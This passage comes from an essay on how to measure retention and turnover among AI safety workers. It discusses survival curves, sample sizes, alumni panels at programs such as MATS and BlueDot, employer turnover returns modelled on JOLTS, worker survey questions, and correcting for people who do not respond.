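But exits often come early, so assuming a constant annual rate can give the wrong retention estimate. *Describing Discrete-Time Event Occurrence Data*, a web chapter based on Singer and Willett's textbook, follows 3,941 teachers for up to twelve years. In the first year 11.6 percent left, compared with 8.9 percent of the remaining teachers in the fifth year and 1.3 percent in the twelfth. Applying the first-year rate to every year would predict that 29 percent were still teaching after ten years, but the estimate from the data was 43 percent. A constant rate chosen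 to match the ten-year figure, about 8 percent a year, would predict that 65 percent were still teaching after five years, when the estimate was 57 percent.

The Swedish family doctors in *GP turnover in a multiprofessional team-based primary care system* show a similar pattern. Median annual turnover at their health centers was 30 percent. At a constant rate, 83 percent of the doctors present at the start would have left within five years, but at the median center 67 percent did. Researchers cannot detect such a pattern from a single total. *Retention in EA* found that a constant dropout rate of 14.5 percent a year could produce a survey's overall dropout of 42 percent, but so could other combinations of early and late exits.

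A group's exit rate can fall even if nobody becomes more committed. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the entrants have a 30 percent chance of leaving each year, half have a 5 percent chance, and these chances never change. The group's exit rate falls from 17.5 percent in the first year to about 11 percent in the fifth because the people most likely to leave have gone. A funder who saw this decline and paid for more support in the first year might improve retention less than they expected.

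Rapid growth can instead raise the field's overall turnover rate. If 20 percent of newcomers and 5 percent of experienced people leave each year, a field where one person in five is a newcomer loses 8 percent of its people annually. If growth raises the share of newcomers to half, the field loses 12.5 percent, even though neither group's rate has changed. These numbers are also invented, but AI safety has grown fast enough for the effect to matter. Comparisons between years should therefore separate people by how long they have been in the field.

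| Question | Suitable estimate |
|---|---|
| How many staff must employers replace each year? | Annual turnover, counting employer exits |
| How many new fellows will stay at least three years? | Kaplan-Meier curve from the date of entry |
| How stable is the current workforce? | One-year retention of everyone in the field on a given date |
| Are people leaving faster than last year? | Exit rate per person-year, by time since entry |
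| How many people does the field lose to capabilities work? | Cumulative incidence for that destination |
| How many former fellows work in AI safety now? | Share in the field today, including those who returned |

### How many people a study needs

Suppose annual retention has been 95 percent and researchers want to detect a fall to 90 percent, which would double the exit rate. They usually accept a 5 percent chance of reporting a change when there has been none (the significance level) and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (the power).

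In a sample of n people with true retention p, the observed rate typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error. To count as a change at the 5 percent level, the observed rate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from 95 percent. For 80 percent of samples to pass that test when true retention is 90 percent, the cutoff must also be 0.842 standard errors above 90 percent. The five-point gap therefore has to cover both distances:

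0.05 = (1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / √n

This gives n ≈ 185, the same figure published in a 2021 retention study of the effective altruism community. With 185 people, the researchers would expect about nine exits in a normal year and report a fall in retention if more than 15 left.

The calculation treats the 95 percent as known exactly. That makes sense for a fixed target, but if the 95 percent comes from an earlier cohort, it is uncertain too. To compare two cohorts of equal size, researchers need this many people in each:

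n = ((1.96 × √(2 × 0.925 × 0.075) + 0.842 × √(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10)) / 0.05)² ≈ 435

The 0.925 is the average of the two retention rates. The total is 870 people, more than four times as many as before.

That would be 29 percent of a field of 3,000. A sample that large is possible for the field as a whole but not for most of the comparisons people would like to make, such as one fellowship against another or governance staff in two countries. A program with 90 fellows a year (an invented number) would have to combine about five years of fellows on each side of the comparison. Smaller changes can't be detected even with the whole field. Detecting a fall from 95 to 93 percent takes about 2,200 people in each group, or twice the entire workforce on the lowest recent estimate.

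These figures also assume that people leave independently, but a lost grant or the closing of a team can cause several people to leave at once. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the average number of people per team and r measures how similar teammates' outcomes are. With teams of ten and an r of 0.05 (both invented), the sample size rises from 435 to about 630.

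The alternative is to try to count everyone. If researchers tracked all 2,000 people in a hypothetical field and found that 100 left last year and 115 left this year, they would know without a significance test that exits rose by 15. A test would still help a funder judge whether conditions have worsened. If each person had an independent 5 percent chance of leaving, the yearly total would usually fall between about 80 and 120 by chance, so 115 exits would be weak evidence that conditions had worsened.

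When a count is nearly complete, missing people can cause much more error than chance. Suppose the researchers trace 1,800 of the 2,000 and find that 90 percent stayed. If the other 200 were a random group, the margin of error would be less than half a percentage point. But people who leave a field are probably harder to trace, and retention could be anywhere from 81 percent, if all 200 left, to 91 percent, if they all stayed. Tracing another 100 of them would improve the estimate more than any refinement of the statistics.

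## Following training program alumni over several years

The organizers of fellowships and courses know whom they admitted and when, so their alumni are the easiest people in AI safety to follow over time. Even so, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, lists the share still working in AI safety after one, two and three years as an open question. Some programs have checked on their alumni once, and the gaps in their results show what a panel would have to do better.

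### Checking on alumni once

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. It received 72 responses, from 46 percent of those asked. Of all respondents, 78 percent worked on alignment or control, which is research on giving AI systems the aims their developers intend and on limiting the damage if that fails. This included 49 percent who did so in a job or internship and 29 percent who did independent research.

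If 72 people were 46 percent, MATS must have asked about 157. Roughly 56 of them reported doing this work and 85 did not answer. The share among all 157 therefore depends on what the silent alumni were doing:

lowest possible share = 56 / 157 ≈ 36 percent

highest possible share = (56 + 85) / 157 ≈ 90 percent

The lower figure is the share if none of the alumni who did not respond did alignment work, and the upper figure is the share if all of them did. Both are unlikely, but if about a quarter of the nonrespondents did alignment work, the true share would be only 50 percent, and that possibility cannot be ruled out from the survey.

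A program can get a hint about alumni who never answer a survey from those who answer late. Two MATS alumni who worked on AI capabilities responded only in September 2024, too late for the published statistics, which include just one such person. MATS points out that several other alumni also responded late, so these two do not show that late respondents were different. But a program that records the date of every answer may find that people who needed three reminders had left the field more often than people who needed none. It should then suspect that those who never answered had left even more often.

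The 78 percent figure also combines people who had finished the program less than a year earlier with people who had finished about two years earlier. It may leave out some alumni who work in governance, too. For example, one respondent wanted to continue working on AI policy in the US government, which could well be AI safety work but is neither alignment nor control.

After five months, MATS contacted 18 extension fellows, half of a group of 36. Three of the 18 were unemployed, so the unemployment rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 8 to 58 percent. Five months is also early to ask, because people need time to apply for jobs after a program, as MATS acknowledges. Some of the three may have found a safety job by the following spring, but finding out would require another survey.

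More recently, in an invitation to apply for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80 percent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, after 446 fellows in four years. We can't tell whether this is a small improvement on the 78 percent without knowing how many of the 446 MATS had traced and which security jobs it counted.

BlueDot's 2022 alignment course had 342 participants, and staff judged from application forms, CVs and LinkedIn profiles that 18 of them already worked on AI safety. In January 2024 staff surveyed alumni, and they also searched profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of safety work. They concluded that 123 alumni now worked on AI safety roughly full time. That is 36 percent of the 342 participants, although the published figure is 37 percent.

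This method avoids dropping people who ignore a survey, but it probably counts some of them as outside the field because they have little online presence. The 342 are the people who received an offer, and some of them may have done very little of the course, since the organizers had no reliable record in 2022 of who attended each session.

More importantly for a study of turnover, the increase from 18 to 123 is a net change. The published analysis treats the additional 105 as people who entered AI safety after the course, which is correct only if all of the original 18 were still in the field. If four of them had left, the same total would include 109 newcomers. Anyone who took a safety job in late 2022 and left it a year later would not appear in either count.

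### A group rebuilt from a 2014 list

Researchers can get long-term results without waiting years by finding out what happened to people on old attendance lists. The best example comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and from which many people have entered AI safety. A 2020 review of how many people drop out of the movement used a list of 69 people who had attended a weekend retreat in 2014. Several people who knew the community judged from their own knowledge whether each person was still involved, and checked engagement records when they were unsure. They estimated that about ten of the 69, or 14 percent, had dropped out in six years.

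The list also recorded people's roles at the time. Only one of the 24 speakers had dropped out, compared with about nine of the other 45 attendees. None of the 14 people listed as staff had clearly dropped out, though two had become less involved. These numbers are small, and if speaking had nothing to do with staying, one or none of the ten dropouts would be a speaker about 7 percent of the time. Still, people who already had a prominent role were plausibly less likely to leave, and a study that recorded only an overall rate would miss this.

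The 14 percent is not an estimate of exits from AI safety, because the reviewers counted people as still involved if they did at least as much as someone who keeps a pledge to give away 10 percent of their income. A software engineer who donated to charity could count. Some attendees had helped found the movement and others had only just heard of it, so left truncation is a problem here too. The reviewers probably also knew more about the speakers than about someone who came to one retreat.

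The list is especially useful because someone wrote it before anyone knew who would leave. Another estimate in the same review compares two surveys of the movement without such a list. About 1,500 people took the 2014 survey, and 885 people who took the 2018 survey said they had joined by 2014. This suggests a loss of about 40 percent in four years, but anyone who was still active in 2018 and didn't fill in the survey would look like a dropout.

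AI safety programs could reconstruct their early groups in the same way if they use the original admissions lists rather than their current mailing lists. They can't recover what people planned, how they were funded or how committed they felt when they started. The review recommended choosing a group in advance, recording characteristics that might predict dropout, and making a major effort to find everyone five years later. An alumni panel does this with more frequent contact.

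### Enrolling people when they start

Organizers should enroll everyone they admit in the tracking study before the program begins, including people who later quit. A list of graduates would leave out those people, who may be among the most likely to leave the field. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics takes a similar approach in its *Survey of Doctorate Recipients (SDR)*, which began in 1973 and covers people with doctorates in science, engineering or health. The agency draws its sample from an annual census of everyone who receives a research doctorate in the United States, so people can be sampled whether or not they go on to work in science.

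The first questionnaire should record each person's current career state, any earlier AI safety work, when they entered the field, when their funding ends and what they hope to do next. A funded AI safety fellowship counts as being in the field, so a new MATS fellow may have entered it on the first day of the program. Most people on an introductory course have no safety job yet. They can join the panel at once, but their time at risk of leaving the field begins only when they start paid or funded safety work, which some never will.

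Each person then needs a permanent ID, preferably a random number, with names and email addresses kept in a separate file. The ID lets researchers connect someone's answers after a change of surname or employer. If the programs share one system, it also prevents someone who takes a BlueDot course and later becomes a MATS fellow from being counted twice. MATS could compare fellows' career plans with what they did only in the extension cases where it had information on both. With IDs and a baseline questionnaire, it could have made this comparison for everyone who answered the follow-up.

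A personal email address is better than a university or work address, which the participant may lose access to after leaving. Organizers should also ask for contact details for two people who are likely to know where the participant is in five years. At least one should be outside AI safety, such as a sibling or an old friend, because former colleagues may lose touch with someone who leaves the field.

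Established panels use the same precaution. The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997 (NLSY97) has followed Americans born in the early 1980s since they were teenagers, and interviewers ask for details of relatives and friends at every interview. *Retention strategies in longitudinal cohort studies* (Teague, Youssef and colleagues, 2018) compared 143 longitudinal studies. Those that completed a detailed contact form at the start typically kept 91 percent of their participants, compared with 78 percent in other studies. But only seven studies used such a form, and the difference was no longer clear after accounting for other methods. The form takes a few minutes to fill in, so it is worth using even if the true benefit is much smaller.

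### Waves and questions

Annual waves would suit AI safety, with an extra short one about six months after a program ends, when many people will be between posts. NCSES runs its survey every two years, but a gap that long would be risky in a field where contracts can last a few months. In each wave, everyone should describe their situation on the same date, even if they answer weeks apart. NCSES asks about the week of February 1, though it takes about six months to collect the answers.

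The main questionnaire should be short enough to answer in about five minutes:

1. What was your main paid or funded work on October 1?
2. About what share of your working time went to reducing serious risks from AI?
3. Which jobs, grants, studies and periods without work have you had since you last answered, and in which months did they start and end?
4. If you have stopped doing AI safety work, what was the main reason?
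5. Are your email address and the details of your two contacts still correct?

The third question lets researchers fill the gap left by a missed wave if the person answers a later one. Suppose someone answers in October 2026, misses 2027 and answers again in 2028. If they report that they worked at a bank from June 2027 to February 2028 and then returned to safety research, the researchers know that this person was away for less than twelve months and did not leave the field. The NLSY79, an American panel that began in 1979, collects job histories in this way. Aughinbaugh, Pierret and Rothstein note in *Attrition and Its Implications in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979* that these histories fill in important information when people return after missing an interview.

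Organizers will want to add questions about pay, management, burnout and the latest funding news. They can put these in a separate section that changes from year to year. NCSES, for example, asks a core set of questions in every round and rotates the special topics. The core questions need to stay the same, because a change in wording between 2027 and 2028 could look like a change in people's careers. The *Supporting Statement for The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997* also cautions that badly designed questions can annoy people and make them less likely to take part again.

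NCSES also shows respondents some of their previous answers about employment to reduce the work of filling in the form. An AI safety panel could display the job someone reported last year and ask what has changed. It should still ask everyone about their current duties, because people who moved from safety to capabilities work within the same company might otherwise just confirm their employer's name.

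New participants should join every year. NCSES adds a sample of 10,000 recent graduates in each round, while the NLSY97 has followed only its original members. An AI safety panel that followed only its original members would show how the careers of people who entered in, say, 2027 developed, but not whether people who entered in 2030 were leaving sooner.

### When people stop answering

Some loss of participants is normal. The groups studied by Teague and colleagues kept an average of 73.5 percent of their members over an average of just over four years. The NLSY97 has done well by comparison. According to its *Retention vs response rate*, interviewers reached 93.3 percent of the original 8,984 people in the second round and 74.7 percent in the twentieth, in 2021.

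Participation fell to 7,338 people in 2005 but rose to 7,559 the following year, because some people who had missed an interview came back. They could return because interviewers keep approaching everyone, including people who did not take part last time. Aughinbaugh and colleagues think this policy is probably the main reason for high participation in the NLSY79 as well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sample Retention and Reasons for Non‐Interview* reports 6,413 interviews in the NLSY79's 2022 round, 43 years after the survey began, or about 74 percent of the eligible people not known to have died.

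NCSES dropped 6,684 people before the 2023 round because they had repeatedly failed to respond, according to its *SF-83-1 Supporting Statement (Part B) for the 2023 Survey of Doctorate Recipients*. This can make sense in a survey of about 125,000 people. A panel of several hundred alumni would save very little by dropping nonrespondents, and it would lose the chance to hear from people who had left AI safety and might answer two years later. The exception is anyone who asks the organizers to stop contacting them.

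Finding people may be easier than persuading them to take part. Of the 2,271 NLSY97 members not interviewed in 2021, 1,741 had refused and only 190 could not be located. Alumni of AI safety programs are probably easier to find than most people, because many have a professional profile or publications. Fewer NLSY97 members refused in the early rounds, with 428 refusals in the second, so a panel that seems to be going well after a year may still lose many people later through long questionnaires or too many requests.

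Letting people answer in different ways helps keep them in a study. Studies that did this, for example by offering telephone as well as face-to-face interviews, typically kept 86 percent of participants, compared with 76 percent in studies that did not. Unlike the result for contact forms, this difference remained clear when Teague and colleagues accounted for other methods. The total number of methods a study used made no clear difference. In an AI safety panel, someone who ignores an online form might answer a message that asks only whether they still work on AI safety. NCSES similarly offers a shorter questionnaire to people who have not responded after five months.

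Teague and colleagues also found that studies using reminders and similar follow-up methods kept 76 percent of their participants, compared with 86 percent in studies that didn't use them. This doesn't show that reminders drive people away, because researchers chose whether to use them, and those who are losing participants have more reason to do so. Reminders were also among the most common methods in *Participant retention practices in longitudinal clinical research studies with high retention rates*, which covered 19 studies that had kept at least 80 percent of their participants for a year or more.

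The evidence on payments has the same problem. Teague and colleagues found no clear difference between studies that offered cash or vouchers and studies that didn't. But an earlier review, *A systematic review of the effect of retention methods* (Booker, Harding and Benzeval, 2011), concluded that incentives helped, especially larger ones. Eleven of its 28 studies were randomized trials, which makes it the better guide to whether payment works. Whether to pay before or after people respond is less certain. In a 2003 experiment, NCSES got a better response by sending a $30 check with the request than by promising $50 afterwards, but in a survey of high school students, a gift card worked better when it came after they had answered.

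Even a large effort to reach people may not raise the response rate. In 2023, NCSES planned to contact some people by up to 11 letters and seven emails, as well as by telephone. It hoped to raise the survey's response rate from 65 to 70 percent, but the rate stayed at 65 percent. Asking people again after a firm refusal achieves even less. In 2021, NCSES invited at most 86 people who had previously given what it calls a "hostile refusal", and four took part.

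If someone doesn't respond, the organizers can try their other addresses, then the two contacts, then a search of public profiles. MATS planned to look up where its alumni worked because the survey data were incomplete. Automated searches still need checking. *Strategies to Maximize Batch Locating Service Data in Longitudinal Studies* (Wong and Lan, 2024) describes how the doctorate survey sent lists of people to a commercial search service in 2023. The service returned some contact details for most of them, but 80 percent of the cases still qualified for a search by hand, often because the details were old or doubtful. Wong and Lan also warn that a poor match can send an invitation to the wrong person. In an AI safety panel, a wrong match could also lead organizers to record that an alumnus had left the field when they had actually found someone else with the same name.

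The organizers should record whether each career state came from the person, a contact or a profile.

### Correcting for people who did not answer

If an AI safety panel matches the doctorate survey's 65 percent response rate and 90 percent of respondents are still in the field, true retention could be anywhere from about 59 to 94 percent without further information about those who did not answer. Weighting can produce a single estimate by using what the organizers already know about them.

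In an invented group of 100 alumni, 60 are active, meaning that they attended an alumni event or posted in the program's online group during the previous year. The other 40 are inactive. The active people are more likely to respond:

| | Alumni | Answered | Still in the field, among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 60 | 48 (80 percent) | 43 (90 percent) |
| Inactive | 40 | 10 (25 percent) | 5 (50 percent) |

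The raw result is 48 out of 58, or 83 percent. But active alumni make up 60 percent of the group and 83 percent of the answers. To correct this, each respondent gets a weight:

weight = 1 / probability of answering

An active respondent has a weight of 1 / 0.80 = 1.25 and an inactive one has a weight of 1 / 0.25 = 4. In other words, each inactive person who answered also represents three who did not. The corrected estimate is:

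weighted retention = (43 × 1.25 + 5 × 4) / 100 ≈ 74 percent

Researchers can group people by any characteristic that is known for everyone and related to both answering the survey and leaving the field. Location might be one. When MATS surveyed its extension fellows at the end of the program, most of the 16 who answered had worked in its London office, although nearly half of the whole group was remote. In a panel, researchers can also use answers from earlier waves. People who were between safety jobs last October, for example, may be more likely both to leave the field and to stop answering, so it makes sense to group them separately.

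Groups defined by several characteristics soon become too small. NCSES instead uses a statistical model to predict each person's chance of responding, then groups people with similar chances. It also reduces the most extreme weights so that a few unusual respondents do not dominate the result. When an analysis needs answers from more than one wave, the weight is based on the product of the chances for each wave. Someone with an 80 percent chance of answering the first wave and then a 90 percent chance of answering the second has a 72 percent chance of answering both, so their weight is 1 / 0.72, or about 1.39.

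Weighting works only if the people who answered in each group resemble those who did not. In the example, suppose that 12 of the 40 inactive alumni are still in the field and 28 have left, and that five of the 12 and five of the 28 answer. The table and the weighted estimate are the same as before, but if 90 percent of the active alumni have stayed, true retention is 66 percent. The weights corrected for the lower response rate among inactive alumni, but not for the fact that, within that group, those who had left answered less often than those who had stayed.

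People who leave AI safety could easily be more likely to drop out of an alumni survey. Aughinbaugh and colleagues found that dropout from the NLSY79 was fairly random with respect to people's work, marital status and number of children, but that survey covers life in general rather than one career. Someone who has quit AI safety may see little point in answering a questionnaire about it, or may not want to explain the decision to the people who trained them.

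The estimate is also sensitive to each answer when few people in a group respond. If six of the ten inactive respondents were still in the field instead of five, weighted retention would rise from 74 to 78 percent. If nobody in the inactive group had responded, there would be no answers from that group to weight.

A good check is to choose some of the people who didn't answer at random and make an exceptional effort to find them. In the example, the researchers might pick ten of the 30 inactive alumni who didn't answer and learn that two are still in the field. They would then estimate that six of the 30 are. Adding the five who answered and are still in the field gives 11 of 40. Overall retention would be about 65 percent, closer to the true 66 percent than the original 74. Ten people give only a rough estimate, and the method works less well if some of them can't be found, but it would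 still be a better use of staff time than sending everyone another reminder. Because programs have an interest in good results, they should also publish how many people they enrolled and how many answered, so that readers can calculate the lowest and highest possible figures.

### People who never took a program

However thorough its follow-up, an alumni panel misses people who entered the field without attending a training program, such as an engineer who transfers to a safety team at an AI company, a professor whose research turns toward AI safety, or an experienced lawyer whom a policy organization hires directly. It also includes few people with long careers in the field. MATS began its first program in the winter of 2021–22, so even its earliest alumni had finished less than five years before October 2026.

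People who never attended a training program might leave AI safety more or less often than alumni. Alumni deliberately chose the field and have friends in it, but many go on to temporary positions. An engineer at an AI company may have a secure job but also be able to move to a team outside safety within a week. Because these differences could make retention higher or lower among alumni, researchers should describe the results as the retention of program alumni and not adjust them to represent the whole workforce.

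Programs can also invite rejected applicants to join the panel. BlueDot's 2022 course received 450 applications and made 342 offers, leaving 108 rejected applicants, some of whom may have entered AI safety anyway. Tracking them would show how some careers develop without the course. However, a simple comparison with alumni could not prove that the course made people stay in the field, because the organizers chose the applicants they thought most promising.

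## Surveying workers and employers across organizations

An engineer who transfers to a safety team from elsewhere in an AI company will not be on any fellowship's list. The company knows when the transfer happened, so researchers can ask it to fill in an employer return, a short form that reports how many people joined and left during a period. To learn whether the engineer plans to stay and why, researchers can use a worker survey, which goes to individuals regardless of who employs them.

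### A form for employers

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) runs a monthly version of the employer return, the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey. According to the *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*, the survey randomly samples about 21,000 workplaces. The form takes about ten minutes to complete, by official estimate. BLS's *Data Definitions* divides departures into quits, layoffs and discharges, and other separations, which include retirements, deaths and transfers to other locations.

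Some of these definitions would not suit AI safety. JOLTS ignores moves within a workplace, such as a manager's transfer from a grocery store's dairy division to its meat division, an example BLS gives. It would therefore not count a researcher who moved from an AI company's safety team to its pretraining team as having left. An AI safety survey has to count the people who do safety work, not everyone on the payroll. JOLTS also excludes outside contractors and consultants, which would miss many people in AI safety, and it groups the end of a short-term job with layoffs and discharges, which would make expired contracts look like dismissals.

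Here is a completed return from an invented AI company. Employers would fill in one copy for employees and another for fellows and contractors.

| AI safety employees | People |
|---|---|
| In post on October 1, 2025 | 40 |
| Hired from an AI safety post at another organization | 6 |
| Hired from anywhere else | 9 |
| Moved in from other work at the company | 3 |
| Left safety work at the company | 13 |
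| In post on October 1, 2026 | 45 |

A second table shows how the 13 left and where they went:

| How they left | Another AI safety post | Other AI work | Outside AI | Not known | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resigned | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Contract ended | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Laid off or dismissed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Moved to other work at the company | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Retirement, disability or death | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
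| Total | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 13 |

The researchers can then check that the numbers are consistent:

closing headcount = opening headcount + hires + moves in − leavers = 40 + 15 + 3 − 13 = 45

If the company had entered 47, someone should ask why. Perhaps it included two contractors in October 2026 but not in October 2025. BLS makes a similar comparison for the whole country. Hires minus separations in its JOLTS survey should roughly match the change in employment in a much larger survey of employers. The two surveys used to diverge, so BLS now adjusts the JOLTS figures every month. Researchers studying perhaps a hundred AI safety employers could email the ones whose figures don't match.

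The check cannot catch every mistake. Someone who joined in November and left in June is in neither headcount, so the totals still balance if the company leaves them out of both the hires and the leavers. Under the JOLTS instructions, employers include workers who arrive and leave within the same month. An annual return needs a similar instruction, because omitting short stays would understate turnover, most of all at organizations where people leave quickly.

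### Where employers' knowledge ends

The invented company had an average of 42.5 safety employees and 13 departures, so its turnover was 31 percent. Four of the 13 went to other safety posts, four left for other work, and it is unknown where the remaining five went. So between four and nine people, or 9 to 21 percent of the average headcount, left AI safety at least for a while. The company doesn't know whether any of them came back within twelve months, so its survey response can't be used to confirm any exits from the field.

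Social care in England shows how much leaving a job can differ from leaving a field. NHFT Libraries' *Vacancies in social care increase by 52%* (2022) reports turnover of 29 percent, with about 400,000 people leaving their jobs, but around 63 percent of the workforce had been in another care role before. The 63 percent figure describes where workers came from, not the share of leavers who stayed in care. In a growing field, these two shares can differ widely. Suppose, for illustration, that AI safety employers lose 100 people in a year and hire 200, and that 50 people move directly from one of these employers to another. Those 50 people are a quarter of the recruits but half of the leavers.

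New employers know more about such moves than old ones because they have seen the recruit's CV, so the form asks them how many hires came from other AI safety posts. If every employer answered, researchers could subtract the 50 direct moves from the 100 departures and conclude that the other 50 people went elsewhere. Those 50 would still include people between posts and people living on research grants. If some employers didn't answer, anyone who moved to one of them would appear to have left the field.

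Some employers will probably refuse to report departures. Large AI companies have already declined to tell a columnist how many people work on safety, and a form about departures would require them to disclose more. High turnover could put off job candidates or worry funders. In a nonprofit with seven staff, an entry reading "one person, dismissed" identifies that person to anyone who knows the organization. Even official surveys struggle to get responses. The American Action Forum, a US policy institute, reports that the JOLTS response rate fell from 68 percent in April 2014 to about 33 percent a decade later.

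A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate, and BLS notes that response rates are a poor guide to bias from missing answers. Which employers are missing matters more, and in AI safety a single refusal could leave a large gap. In the March 2026 count of four AI companies, for example, Anthropic had 119 of the 373 safety staff, almost a third.

Employer surveys also miss departures from organizations that have closed. If ten nonprofits have ten staff each, and during the year nine of them lose one person each and the tenth closes, returns from the nine survivors show that 10 percent of staff left, but the true figure is 19 percent. BLS has a related problem with new workplaces, which take about a year to reach its sampling list. Many fail before then, so it uses a statistical model to estimate their hires and departures. AI safety has too few organizations for a reliable model,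 but researchers could ask a closed organization's former director or main funder to fill in a last return.

Employers are more likely to take part if they get something back. Skills for Care, which collects workforce data in English social care, lets care providers compare their figures with other providers', store training records and access training funds. Its dataset covers more than 700,000 staff in over 21,000 locations, according to Care Talk (2025). An AI safety study could send each employer a comparison with organizations of a similar size. A director who learns that their staff resign at twice the rate of staff elsewhere has a reason to complete the survey again.

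### Questions for workers

For the worker survey, researchers should invite people by name from the frame, and invite the same people again the following year. The core questions could be:

1. Who pays for your main work, and what is your role?
2. About what share of your working time goes to reducing serious risks from AI?
3. In which month did you start this role, and in which month did you first do paid or funded AI safety work?
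4. Does your contract or funding have an end date? If so, when is it?
5. What is the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that you will leave your current employer or funder in the next 12 months?
6. What is the chance that in 12 months you will not be doing any paid or funded AI safety work?
7. If you did stop doing AI safety work, what would be the most likely reason?

Questions 5 and 6 need to be separate because someone at a nonprofit who is about to join an AI company's safety team might answer 90 percent to one and 5 percent to the other. The date in question 4 can help predict departures that respondents do not want. For example, if 60 of 400 respondents (invented numbers) have funding that ends by June, a funder has several months to decide whether to renew any of it.

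Everyone should answer question 7, including people who expect to stay. If 30 percent of those likely to leave choose poor management, and so do 30 percent of those likely to stay, management probably isn't what separates the two groups. The options should include the end of funding, pay, management, burnout, doubts about whether the work is useful, a better offer, and family or location. Employers must never see individual answers, and answers about burnout or a bad manager need extra protection.

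As in an alumni panel, the wording, answer options and order of the questions should stay the same between waves. "Have you considered leaving?" and "Do you intend to leave?" sound similar, but many more people will say yes to the first. If a question has to change, researchers can randomly give half the respondents the old version and half the new one for one wave. If, hypothetically, 20 percent say yes to the old version and 28 percent to the new one, researchers can estimate that the new wording adds eight points, and they won't mistake that difference for a change in people's plans.

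### Why an open survey is not a panel

It is much easier to post a link every year and let anyone respond, as the EA Survey of people in effective altruism does. A 2018 survey analysis tried to estimate from it how many people stay in the movement, and the results show the problems that arise when different people answer each time.

Respondents could give an email address, which the organizers encrypted and used to match answers across years. Of the people who took the 2015 survey, said they were effective altruists and gave an address, 16 percent appeared in 2017 with the same address and 15 percent in 2018. Of those who gave an address in 2017, 27 percent appeared in 2018. (The analysis's summary describes the 16 percent as retention after four to five years, but its table shows a gap of two.)

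The number of people who left the movement can't be inferred from the match rate alone, because a match also required someone to answer the survey again, give an address again and use the same one. Suppose that 85 percent stayed, 50 percent of those answered, 80 percent of those gave an address and 80 percent of those used the old one. The match rate would be 0.85 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.80, or 27 percent. It would also be 27 percent if nobody had left and 42 percent had answered, with the other rates unchanged.

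The figures are also implausible as retention rates, because they would mean the movement lost 84 percent of the 2015 group in two years and almost nobody in the third. More likely, a small group of enthusiasts answers nearly every survey and most other people answer occasionally.

The analysis also used stated joining dates to compare early and later surveys, the method that gave the 40 percent loss mentioned earlier, and put retention at about 60 percent after four to five years. The method does not depend on email addresses, but it compares the sizes of two groups that may contain different people:

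apparent retention = true retention × later response rate / earlier response rate

For example, if half of a movement answers the early survey and only 37 percent of those who remain answer the later one, true retention of 80 percent looks like 59 percent. The analysis's author thought the method might make retention look too high, because people who joined early but skipped the first survey could answer the later one and be counted in place of people who had left. A reader replied that people might also tire of the survey and stop answering, which would make retention look too low. The author agreed. Without the response rates, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

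The highest estimate, about 74 percent after five years, comes from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away 10 percent of their income. In 2014 it reported that 1.7 percent of members left each year and another 4.7 percent went silent, meaning that they had not replied to its roughly annual messages for two years. It put the share who stopped donating at 5.8 percent a year, and 0.942⁵ is about 0.74. The result depends heavily on what the silent members were doing:

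| Assumption about silent members | Lost each year | Retention after five years |
|---|---|---|
| All still donate | 1.7 percent | 92 percent |
| Most have stopped, as the published total implies | 5.8 percent | 74 percent |
| All have stopped | 6.4 percent | 72 percent |

This estimate also assumes that one year's losses repeat every year. It measures whether people keep a promise to donate, which they can do without any other contact with the movement. The analyst guessed that true retention was close to 60 percent, but acknowledged that each source had drawbacks.

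Later surveys did not solve the matching problem. Rethink Priorities' *Engagement*, an analysis of the 2020 EA Survey, notes that researchers can follow the average respondent across only 1.3 surveys. It also warns that dropout can distort comparisons between groups. In AI safety, for instance, if nonprofit staff answered every year but company staff answered only when they felt enthusiastic, company staff would seem more committed even if they weren't.

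If the organizers of an AI safety survey also use an open link to reach people missing from the sampling frame, they should report those answers separately. They can invite people who respond through the link to join the panel, but those people's time at risk in the study starts only when they join.

### The survey in which 45 percent had considered leaving

In 2026, Spencer Greenberg's organization Clearer Thinking surveyed people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. On an 80,000 Hours podcast in July, Greenberg said that 45 percent of respondents had at least considered cutting back or leaving, and 52 percent felt that psychological challenges at least moderately harmed their effectiveness. The most common complaint was trouble switching off after work, at 68 percent, and 59 percent reported some burnout, but few seemed to have an anxiety or depressive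 disorder.

Between 60 and 110 people answered, depending on the question. Rodriguez (2026), who interviewed Greenberg, gives the total as approximately 80. For a random sample of 80, the margin of error on the 45 percent would be about 11 points either way. But Clearer Thinking recruited people through an open link on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post said the survey was about psychological challenges, which gave people who were struggling an obvious reason to respond.

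A small difference in willingness to answer could have a large effect on a survey's results. Suppose that 600 of 3,000 eligible people, or 20 percent, have considered cutting back or leaving. If 6 percent of those 600 respond and just under 2 percent of the other 2,400 do, there will be 36 responses from the first group and 44 from the second, so the survey's estimate will be 45 percent. The bias could also go the other way, because exhausted people may not want to fill in a form about their exhaustion.

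Julian Hazell brought the results to a wider audience in his post *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem seem…* (2026). He acknowledges that respondents selected themselves but still thinks the rates are high. He assumes that people in AI safety resemble the other respondents, though he says he has not checked. A commenter used GPT to find a comparison for the 45 percent, a survey of postdocs in which 51 percent had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. The questions differ, since the 45 percent includes people who only thought about cutting back.

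The survey is still useful for deciding what to ask in a larger study, since the problems its respondents reported most often would make sensible answer options. But it cannot be used to estimate an exit rate, partly because it was also open to people who had already left this kind of work.

### Whether people who plan to leave do so

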